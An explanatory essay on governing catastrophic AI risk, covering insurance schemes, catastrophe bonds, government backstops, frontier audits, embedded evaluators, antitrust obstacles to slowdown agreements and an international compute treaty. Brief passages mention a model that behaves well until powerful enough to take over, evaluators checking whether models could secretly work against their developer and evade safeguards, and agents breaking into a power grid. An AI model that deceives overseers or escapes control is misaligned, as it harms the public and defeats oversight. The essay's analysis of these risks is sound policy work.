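Insurance turns a possible future loss into a yearly premium. If a company wants $2 billion of cover and the insurer estimates a 1 percent chance each year of paying it all, the premium has to be at least $20 million. A company that halves the risk saves $10 million a year, provided the insurer can see the improvement. The insurer can also inspect the company, require certain precautions, exclude some dangers from the policy, or refuse to sell one.

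But an insured company has less to lose from an accident, so it may take less care, which is called moral hazard. Trout's test is whether the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard, and the record is mixed. In one American study, drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them became 30 percent safer. Insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes made pollution worse, while insurance against large spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm.

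The pollution results make sense because an insurer that could lose a large sum on one policy has good reason to inspect the customer. According to people in the industry, policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Insurers also do more to prevent losses when they specialise in one industry and have few competitors. Otherwise, a rival can wait until an insurer has made a customer safer, then win that customer with a lower price.

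Experience with cyber insurance is a reason for caution about relying on insurers to reduce AI risk. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI website, praises cyber insurers for sending applicants long questionnaires about their security and charging less for good safeguards. But questionnaires are weak evidence of safety if nobody checks the answers. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff were much more critical of cyber insurers, CSIS reports. They found that insurers competed on price more than on security, enforced their requirements inconsistently, and paid ransoms that arguably financed further attacks.

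Trout expects insurance to work unusually well for catastrophic AI accidents, because there are only a few frontier developers to inspect and their incentives are badly distorted. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) states that the research predates that job and that AIUC did not fund it. The argument is worth considering, but Trout's job creates an obvious interest in mandatory insurance.

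Even with better inspection, the argument has another limit, because an insurer loses nothing more once the damage exceeds the policy limit. If it covers $20 billion, the shortcut's extra 0.1 percent risk adds only $20 million a year to its expected losses. It could let the company take the shortcut in return for a slightly higher premium, and both would profit at the public's expense. Insurers therefore have the right incentives only for disasters not much larger than the sums they cover.

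Trout replies that measures against smaller catastrophes should also reduce the risk of extinction, insofar as the two are correlated. This is plausible for better sandboxes and monitoring, but less so for a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to take over, because such a model would cause no smaller catastrophes to prevent.

### The nuclear precedent

Insurers faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when they would not cover commercial nuclear power at any price the electricity companies could afford. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 brought the government in to share the risk, and Congress has since extended the act to 2065. Trout and colleagues describe three layers of cover:

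| Layer | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | About $500 million | Insurers, in return for premiums from plant operators |
| Industry pool | About $13 billion | All operators, after an accident |
| Government | The excess | Taxpayers |

An accident that cost $5 billion would use up the first $500 million layer and leave $4.5 billion for the pool. With roughly 100 reactors in the country, operators would pay about $45 million per reactor, even if they had nothing to do with the accident. They therefore have a financial reason to care about each other's safety. An accident that cost $100 billion would exhaust both private layers and leave $86.5 billion to the government.

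The first layer comes from American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only the nuclear industry. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants, and bases each premium partly on an engineering score. The operators also insure themselves through a mutual they own, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which Trout and colleagues consider critical to the industry's ability to regulate itself. However, this mutual mainly covers damage to its members' own plants. An AI mutual for catastrophes would mostly cover harm to other people, so its members would have less reason to be strict.

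CSIS points out that a reactor accident happens at one known site under a single federal regulator, while a fault in a widely used AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. The cost per company would also be much higher than in the nuclear scheme. CSIS describes Trout and colleagues' version of that scheme for AI as having about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. If five developers shared a $20 billion pool equally, each would owe $4 billion, perhaps just as the disaster was destroying demand for its products.

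### The market in 2026

CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI losses from policies that businesses routinely buy, and that state regulators have approved over 80 percent of requests for such exclusions. W.R. Berkley's exclusion applies to any "actual or alleged" use of AI, so a business could lose its cover merely because someone suing it alleged that it used AI. AIG, however, has said that it has no current plans to use its new exclusion.

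Frontier developers can buy only limited insurance. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, and specialist insurers offer at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times OpenAI's reported cover, to settle a copyright case, and is paying from its own funds.

One reason for the shortage is that AI losses may be correlated. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 businesses $1 million of cover each, and each business has a 1 percent yearly chance of a full claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million in an average year and almost never more than $130 million. If all the businesses rely on the same AI model, and a single fault in it would hit them all at once, the average is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year when the fault occurs. According to Trout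 and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments.

Insurers also have trouble knowing what they are covering. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, assessed generative AI against nine standard criteria for an insurable risk. It failed three, including those on the largest possible loss and the insurer's knowledge of what the customer is doing. Past losses are also a poor guide to future ones, since false statements by chatbots and other AI failures have cost companies anywhere from 812 Canadian dollars to many millions.

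The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think such worries are exaggerated. They note that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market to develop, as it did for cyberattacks. They may well be right about everyday losses. But the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, and insurers learned from a series of large but survivable breaches.

CSIS worries mainly that businesses will adopt AI more slowly if they cannot insure it. The new exclusions change less for catastrophic risk than they appear to, because Trout found that existing policies almost certainly already excluded warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. An exclusion also leaves the loss with the company, which preserves its incentive to take care, at least up to the amount it can pay. But the public loses the inspections that an insurer would have carried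 out under a large policy.

### Who could cover a catastrophe

Several proposals would supply the missing cover. They differ in who pays, who checks the developer, and how much money they could raise.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who inspects | Money available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory insurance | Developers, through premiums | The insurer | At most about $20 billion per company |
| A mutual | Developers, as joint owners | The mutual's staff, with help from members | Mostly what its members can contribute |
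| Catastrophe bonds | Developers pay interest, and investors lose their money after a disaster | Independent assessors | $350 million to $500 million at first |
| Government backstop | Taxpayers, unless the government charges for it | Government, or insurers that cover the first losses | More than any insurer has, but less than the worst harms |

**Mandatory insurance.** The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators do. Trout expects little from a law that requires many companies to buy about $100 million of cover each. Insurers would exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and large developers would use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A captive is not independent of the company it is supposed to discipline. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting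 up captives.

Trout would require only the few frontier developers to buy insurance, with limits of at least $2 billion and no exclusions for biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. Cover from a captive, an insurer the developer itself owns, would not count. Conversations with insurers suggest that they would charge 6 to 10 percent of the limit a year for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and that few would offer much more than $500 million. At 10 percent, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. If no insurer offered such a policy, Trout would have the government threaten to make insurers provide one jointly.

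Insurers have no record of past AI disasters, so they would have to set prices by modelling how one might happen. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Trout finds that insurers are fairly good at pricing dangers they have already thought of, such as nuclear accidents. They were unprepared for the attacks of September 11, 2001, and for business losses during the long Covid lockdowns, because they had not imagined either. A pricing exercise would at least make them look for scenarios they had not considered.

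Insurers' total capital is also small compared with the possible harm. American property and casualty insurers have about $1.1 trillion to back all their policies. Trout and colleagues put the direct health-related losses from Covid-19 in the United States alone at over $10 trillion. An insurer would go bankrupt long before it had paid for a comparable AI disaster. It also has no reason to charge for the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

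Dattani and colleagues want frontier developers to set up and own a mutual insurer that would enforce safety standards, review incidents and pay for shared safety research. Any surplus would return to the developers. They also have most of the expertise needed to judge the risks, and could lend the mutual their engineers to help make up for the lack of loss data. Dattani and colleagues all work for AIUC, as do several of Trout's co-authors. Others work for insurers and brokers, including QBE, Generali and Aon, or for Anthropic and OpenAI, which a mutual would insure.

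A mutual could change the incentives in the AI race, because each developer would pay for its rivals' accidents and so would want them to be careful. A proposal in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, would achieve something similar without an insurer. If a catastrophe cost more than the responsible company could pay, the other frontier companies would owe the rest. In the shortcut example, five companies worth $1 trillion each could together pay $5 trillion, so their combined expected loss would be $5 billion instead of $1 billion. That is still less than the $10 billion gain and far below society's expected loss of $100 billion.

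A mutual would be particularly vulnerable to correlated risks. Its members would use similar methods, and a disaster at one could ruin the market for all of them just when the mutual needed their money. Nuclear operators, by contrast, can usually go on selling electricity after an accident elsewhere. A mutual might also protect its members' shared interests. It could discipline one reckless company, since the others would pay for its mistakes, but it would have less reason to slow the whole industry.

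Catastrophe bonds could bring in money from investors outside the insurance industry. Insurers already use them for hurricanes and earthquakes, and *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026), published by the online magazine AI Frontiers, adapts them to AI. Investors would put money into a separate fund, which would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them yearly interest. If a defined catastrophe happened, the fund would pay out some or all of the money, and the investors would lose that amount.

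Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2 percent a year. Since investors demand more for a risk they do not understand well, they add four to six times that amount, so the developer would pay

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10 to 14 percent a year.

If five developers each paid $10 million, their $50 million would support about $350–500 million in bonds. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years.

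Each developer's rate would depend on an independent index of its safety practices, so a safer company would pay less. On $100 million of bonds, the difference between a 10 percent rate and a 14 percent rate is $4 million a year. That could pay for some extra security staff, but a company would not give up a shortcut worth $10 billion to save it. The index might matter more as a public measure that customers and regulators could use.

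It is difficult to decide when the bond should pay out. If investors pay only after a court ruling, victims may wait for years. A measurable trigger, such as an AI system seizing a certain amount of computing power, would be faster but might not match the actual harm. The bond could also pay out once AI losses across the industry passed a set total, but careful developers would then help pay for losses caused by careless ones. Reti and Weil suggest a combination in which a technical failure freezes the money and a court later decides who receives it.

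Investors in the bond cannot fail to pay, because their money is already in the fund. But they would probably lose it just as their AI shares were falling, so they might demand higher interest or bet against technology companies to protect themselves. Trout and colleagues add that investors could not price the bond until somebody had assessed the developer thoroughly, and that such bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cyber insurance cover.

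Reti and Weil argue that weak demand for the bonds would be a useful warning that the risk is higher than developers or regulators assume. This could be true of disasters that investors expect to survive, but the bond's price would leave out the risk of extinction, because investors who died would have no use for the money whether or not they had bought the bonds.

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop modelled on Price-Anderson but wait to enact it until there are enough data to design it well. Developers and insurers would pay for losses first, so they would still have a financial reason to prevent them. That incentive matters because the US terrorism insurance programme, which charges nothing in advance for its federal support, appears to have encouraged moral hazard.

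The law would also have to define exactly which events the government covers. The drug company Merck and its insurers argued for years over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a 2017 cyberattack, with about $1.4 billion at stake. They settled only in January 2024.

Without a backstop, the government would probably end up paying anyway. After the attacks of 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover so abruptly that aircraft stayed on the ground and building projects stopped until Congress intervened. Companies that expect such a rescue have less reason to take precautions. If the government agreed to a backstop in advance, it could set conditions in return, such as security measures, access for inspectors or regular payments.

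Those payments could deter developers where private insurance cannot. Trout suggests that the government charge developers risk-based premiums even for disasters that no insurer could cover, and spend the money on safety. Such a premium is in effect a tax on risk, which developers pay before any harm occurs, so it does not depend on anyone surviving to make a claim. A $100 billion charge for the shortcut would make the company give it up.

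The government would have to estimate the risk to set the charge, and there would be no market price to correct its estimate. In the shortcut example, an error of 0.01 percentage points would change the charge by $10 billion, as much as the company stood to gain.

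## Verification shared between rival companies and states

Fines, damages and premiums change what a single company gains from a shortcut. Rivals can also restrain each other if each agrees to slow down provided the others do. Each then needs to know whether the others have slowed down, and has little reason to take their word for it.

### A promise that depends on the rival

Suppose two developers each choose whether to slow down or race, and each gets 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each developer gets more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 each.

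With an inspector, each developer can promise to slow down for as long as the inspector confirms that its rival has slowed down too, and to race otherwise. If the inspector is always right and reports immediately, a developer can't get ahead by racing a rival that has made this promise, because the rival starts racing at the same moment. The table shows what the first developer gets.

| First developer's choice | Rival makes the promise | Rival races |
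|---|---|---|
| Make the promise | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 1 | 1 |

Making the promise is never worse for a developer than racing, and it is better if the rival makes it too. A developer can therefore make it without trusting its rival.

This depends on fast detection. Suppose payoffs build up evenly over a year and the inspector takes a fraction d of the year to notice that someone is racing. A developer that races in secret earns at a rate of 4 until then and 1 afterwards, for a total of 1 + 3d. Its rival earns nothing until it finds out and ends up with 1 − d, less than if it had raced from the start. The promise is therefore risky, and worth making only if the other developer is likely enough to keep its own.

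| Time to detect racing | Payoff from racing in secret | Payoff of the deceived rival | How likely the rival must be to keep its promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | Any probability |
| 3 months | 1.75 | 0.75 | 17% |
| 6 months | 2.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 8 months | 3.00 | 0.33 | 100% |

If detection takes longer than eight months, a company or state gains by cheating even when its rival is certain to keep its promise. In a real race the limit would probably be shorter than eight months, because a lead gained in secret stays valuable after the rival reacts.

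Inspection errors do similar damage. If the inspector catches a cheat either immediately or never, cheating is worthwhile when the chance of being caught is below one third. False alarms can also end an agreement that both sides are keeping. If each honest developer has a 5 percent chance of being wrongly accused each month, and any accusation restarts the race, the agreement has a 29 percent chance of lasting a year. At 0.5 percent a month, the chance is 89 percent. The inspector can avoid false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but this slows detection.

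Verification also cannot help developers that would rather all race than all slow down, as the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model do when the danger to their own profits is small. It is most useful to a company that wants to slow down but fears falling behind. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safety applies only if it has strong evidence about all of them, so better verification would make that promise apply more often.

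### What an audit could rule out

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts use confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims. The auditors would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, decision-making and the models it uses only internally. They would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

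The proposal sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What it could expose | What it could not rule out | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to the model and some documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policies | Undisclosed training runs; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
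| AAL-2, moderate | Months; samples of logs and training data, and interviews across the company | Carelessness; selective reporting of good test results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; every model and process, and full records of computing | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring equipment or chips; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
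| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, surprise inspections and tests of the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Completely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in encryption | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable at the time. They expected AAL-2 by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

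Those recommendations would improve safety practices, but they would not support a conditional promise between rivals that distrust each other. An AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone, so a company worried about a competitor's secret training run needs at least AAL-3. The price of several million dollars a year is unlikely to be the obstacle, since a six-week delay could cost a large developer hundreds of millions.

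The greater difficulty is that the company has to open everything to outsiders. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from other industries. In a merger, a "clean team" can examine confidential information but takes no part in decisions where knowing that information could create a conflict of interest. Auditors could work on the company's premises or on devices that it monitors, and each could examine a different part of the business. Software can also let auditors test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with a system called PySyft, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

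Evaluators also have to avoid leaking information themselves. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

An audit's findings may also no longer hold if the developer changes its model or filters the day after the auditors leave. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to each finding and downgrading it automatically when one fails. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as safety culture once or twice a year, examine training runs and incidents when they happen, and monitor the fastest-changing systems continuously. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would assume the worst.

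### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work for an outside organisation but may spend months at a developer. Amodei calls this arrangement the key step for verifying any commitment about pace. Unlike ordinary testers, who see a finished model, embedded evaluators can watch training as it happens and question the people responsible.

In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It calls for evaluators to have as much access as highly privileged employees, private conversations with relevant staff, and protection from retaliation over unwelcome findings. It says they should also keep full editorial control and be able to speak directly to the company's board. The company could remove material from a report only temporarily, and only to protect a few interests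 such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

Anthropic came closest to these conditions. In October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access, and that the company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the METR team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

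METR has already used this freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The disagreement suggests that METR is independent. However, if a pacing agreement relied on the same threshold, one company could honestly believe that it was keeping its promise while its rival's evaluator reported a violation.

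When Anthropic removed evidence from the assessment of its research speed, METR kept the right to disclose the removal and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they cannot check the reasoning.

OpenAI's terms are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations.

| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI |
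|---|---|
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far |
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice |
| Transluce | Review the company's own tests of alignment |
| Goodfire | Study the internal workings of models to monitor training and find faults |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit starting in early December and states that Transluce's access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves Transluce's team members and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Transluce will disclose which requests OpenAI refused.

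Sam Altman had promised evaluators employee-like access in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Von Arx values interviews because employees can tell evaluators what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

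Evaluators who can talk to employees may still be unable to publish what they hear. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which let it use information from these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

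Transluce accepted a more serious restriction. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models. The Hugging Face break-in involved a model of this kind. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, so a body with authority over OpenAI will see the results, but rival companies and the public will not.

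A company can make a conditional promise to a rival without publishing all this evidence. The rival needs only a trustworthy answer to a narrow question, such as whether the company has started a training run it promised to delay. An evaluator could answer yes or no without revealing how the model works. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle tell each company whether the other had slowed down, if both gave it enough access.

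Verification requires a question that evaluators can answer. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone can clearly confirm or refute. Researchers also lack settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. This is a strong objection to promises such as "we will proceed only if the model is safe". It applies much less to a promise to wait 60 days or to limit the computing used for research, because evaluators can check the records.

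### Who pays the evaluators, and who can do the work

Several evaluators avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Transluce takes no payment for its work at OpenAI, which covers the computing costs and provides workspace. Small nonprofit teams with donors can work this way, but yearly audits of every developer would probably need steadier funding.

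If companies paid for the audits, an auditor might soften its findings to keep a client. Financial regulators often doubt an auditor's independence when one client supplies more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. An AI auditor whose only clients were five equally large frontier companies would receive 20 percent from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the auditor could take on other business or that regulators could allow a higher limit, but would rather find a way for someone other than the audited company to pay, and would require this at AAL-3 and above.

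Unpaid evaluators still depend on the company for access, so an evaluator may expect to lose the next invitation if its report is harsh. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, for not addressing this. Bak-Coleman adds that the standard's employment rules do not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. In an invented example, the company offers the evaluator a job at four times the salary during the assessment.

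Something similar may have happened with Goodfire. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but a smaller organisation might find such an offer hard to resist. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's work looks much like contract work for OpenAI, since Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

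The evaluators are also closely connected to each other. Bak-Coleman (2026) notes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the Forum's members grew with money from donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about extinction from AI. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Shared donors could bias evaluators towards finding danger, while hopes of a job in the industry could bias them the other way. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out. Evaluators with more varied donors and backgrounds would be less likely to all miss the same thing.

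Strict rules on conflicts of interest would make the shortage of experts worse, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would forbid a lead auditor to own shares in the audited company, but would let recent employees help with narrow technical tasks if they disclosed their interests. They also propose waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and a public body that would accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. The United States set up a similar body for financial auditors after the Enron accounting scandal.

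None of these rules removes the company's control over access, but a law could. A developer legally required to admit an accredited evaluator could not respond to a critical report by ending the evaluator's access.

### Why an agreement to slow down can be illegal

Antitrust law is meant to stop competitors from making agreements that harm their customers. The main American statute, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If several AI companies agree to delay better models, customers have to keep paying for worse ones, a harm similar to that of an agreement to limit production.

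Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The US Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, because antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial and leaves exceptions to Congress. AI companies could argue that a disaster would harm their customers far more than a delay would, but they could not be sure of winning.

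A company may legally decide on its own to slow down, even if it hopes that others will follow. The legal danger arises when companies agree to slow down together. This makes conditional promises awkward, because the more precisely one company's promise depends on what its rivals do, the more it resembles an offer that they accept by slowing down.

On September 18, 2026, soon after several chief executives had endorsed Amodei's call to pace AI development, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the plaintiffs regard the executives' public statements as an illegal agreement. Similar statements alone are weak evidence of an agreement, since each executive could have reached that view independently. But a successful antitrust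 plaintiff can recover three times its losses, so even a weak case may make companies' lawyers cautious.

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety. He has also written that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Altman said that work on safety need not wait for a waiver. Both may be right, because sharing a method for detecting misbehaving agents restrains competition far less than agreeing on when to release the next model.

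The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify which discussions the government considers acceptable without letting companies fix prices in the name of safety. But it would not stop private customers from suing, as the chatbot subscribers did. Guidance may be enough for sharing safety research, but companies that want to jointly limit how fast they develop AI probably need a statute.

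That statute could have the government set the pace instead of granting an exemption. Companies would then be obeying a law rather than making an agreement, and they would not have to negotiate with each other. Evaluators could also reduce the legal risk by collecting each company's confidential figures and telling the others only whether it had complied. This would keep competitors from learning each other's plans, though it would not legalize an unlawful agreement.

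### A draft agreement between states

An American law would not bind developers in China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused but nobody else did, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Their draft agreement, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would therefore have the United States and China lead a coalition that eventually included nearly every country.

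The draft is much stricter than pacing. It would halt progress towards superintelligence (AI far better than humans at every mental task) until researchers could build it safely, which might take decades. People could keep using existing models.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring by the coalition |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

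Several existing models exceed the upper limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would be dangerous, and they consider it far worse to set the limit too high than too low.

To enforce these limits, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and keep any group of more than 16 H100s (or the equivalent) in a monitored facility. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000. At 40 percent of full speed, they would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so an owner with 16 unmonitored chips could not easily break the upper limit. But the same chips could pass the lower limit in 18 days, so the coalition would need other evidence to find many of the smaller runs.

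Better algorithms would gradually make the limits ineffective. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, then after one year those 16 chips could match today's 10^24 FLOP run in about ten months. The draft would therefore also prohibit some research into algorithms, along with research that could undermine verification. This prohibition is probably the hardest part of the draft to enforce, because inspectors cannot count ideas the way they count chips.

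An executive council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Both countries could collect their own evidence about compliance. Countries that joined could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and the coalition could impose economic sanctions on countries that refused to join.

Scher and colleagues think their limits would have been technically sufficient at the time of writing, but warn that new methods could make them less effective. They also acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. They expect it to require the United States to give up its lead, impose costs on industry, risk leaking secrets through inspections, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 percent.

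The two governments have done far less. In September 2026, during a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote to his November essay. A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, China might take it for a deliberate attack unless someone explained quickly. But the hotline does not limit training, and a government can choose not to report an incident.

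### What arms control suggests

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons even though each assumed the other might cheat. Their first agreements, in 1972, limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Neither had to rely on the other's figures or on a neutral inspector. MIRI's draft borrows this idea by letting each power gather its own evidence.

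Later treaties added inspections. New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed each side up to 18 a year. The two countries exchanged lists of their weapons, gave each missile a unique number, and checked samples of the lists during short-notice visits. A list of chips and their serial numbers could work the same way. A list also makes cheating harder to explain away, because a single unlisted missile or chip is a violation, whatever its owner meant to do with it.

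The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no verification system. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme for about two decades. Compliance is hard to check because a pathogen takes up little space and the same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon. AI research has both problems. Large-scale training is more like a missile force because it needs thousands of specialised chips. This suggests that states could verify limits on large training runs much more easily than limits on research.

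Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 partly for arms control, and mention an agreement between the United States and China as a possible use. Its methods include surprise inspections, taking sample chips apart to look for tampering, and paying rewards to whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing. Several independent audit teams would check the same facts, so that neither country had to rely on a single team that the other might have corrupted.

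AI is harder to control than missiles for two reasons. Training becomes six times as efficient each year, so limits on it would need constant revision, while an arms treaty can keep the same limits for a decade. Private companies also own most of the chips and use them for ordinary business, whereas governments owned the missiles. Even arms treaty checks can lapse easily. New START's inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

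### Secret sites, spying and unequal positions

The most common objection is that a state could train a model at a secret site. A site with 1,000 H100s, which satellites cannot reliably spot, could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a month. The same site would take eight years to reach 10^26, so a low limit gives inspectors time to find a small violator before it trains anything near the present frontier. Algorithmic progress would shorten that time every year.

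Inspectors also do not need to find every site. In the game at the start of this section, a one-third chance of immediate detection was enough to deter cheating. If a secret victory were worth 10 instead of 4, the chance would have to be at least 78 percent. Three independent methods, such as satellites, chip records and whistleblowers, could provide this if each had a 40 percent chance of success, since 1 − 0.6^3 is about 78 percent. But a government that knew the methods would try to defeat all three, so their failures would no longer be independent. No realistic chance of detection would deter a state that valued victory enough.

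Critics also fear that inspectors will spy. This danger is real and grows with the level of assurance, because an inspector has to see nearly everything to rule out deception. Hashes and reruns on trusted computers can reduce the danger. Chip counts reveal even less, mainly how much a country could train, which its rivals probably already know roughly. States could begin with chip counts and add more intrusive checks only if needed.

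Unequal positions may be harder to deal with than cheating or spying, because a country that expects to win may prefer racing even if verification is perfect. Suppose the leader values a race at 3.5 and a joint slowdown at 3, while the follower values a race at 0.5 and a slowdown at 3. Without concessions, the leader will refuse to slow down. But the slowdown is worth 6 in total and the race only 4, so the follower could offer the leader concessions worth 1, perhaps in trade. The leader would then have 4 and the follower 2, and both would be better off than in a race.

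China might have the opposite worry, that a freeze would keep it permanently behind. Scher and colleagues suggest offering access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as a reward for joining, which could make an agreement more attractive. Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China while "holding the line on export controls", which would make it harder to offer China advanced chips in return for limits on their use.
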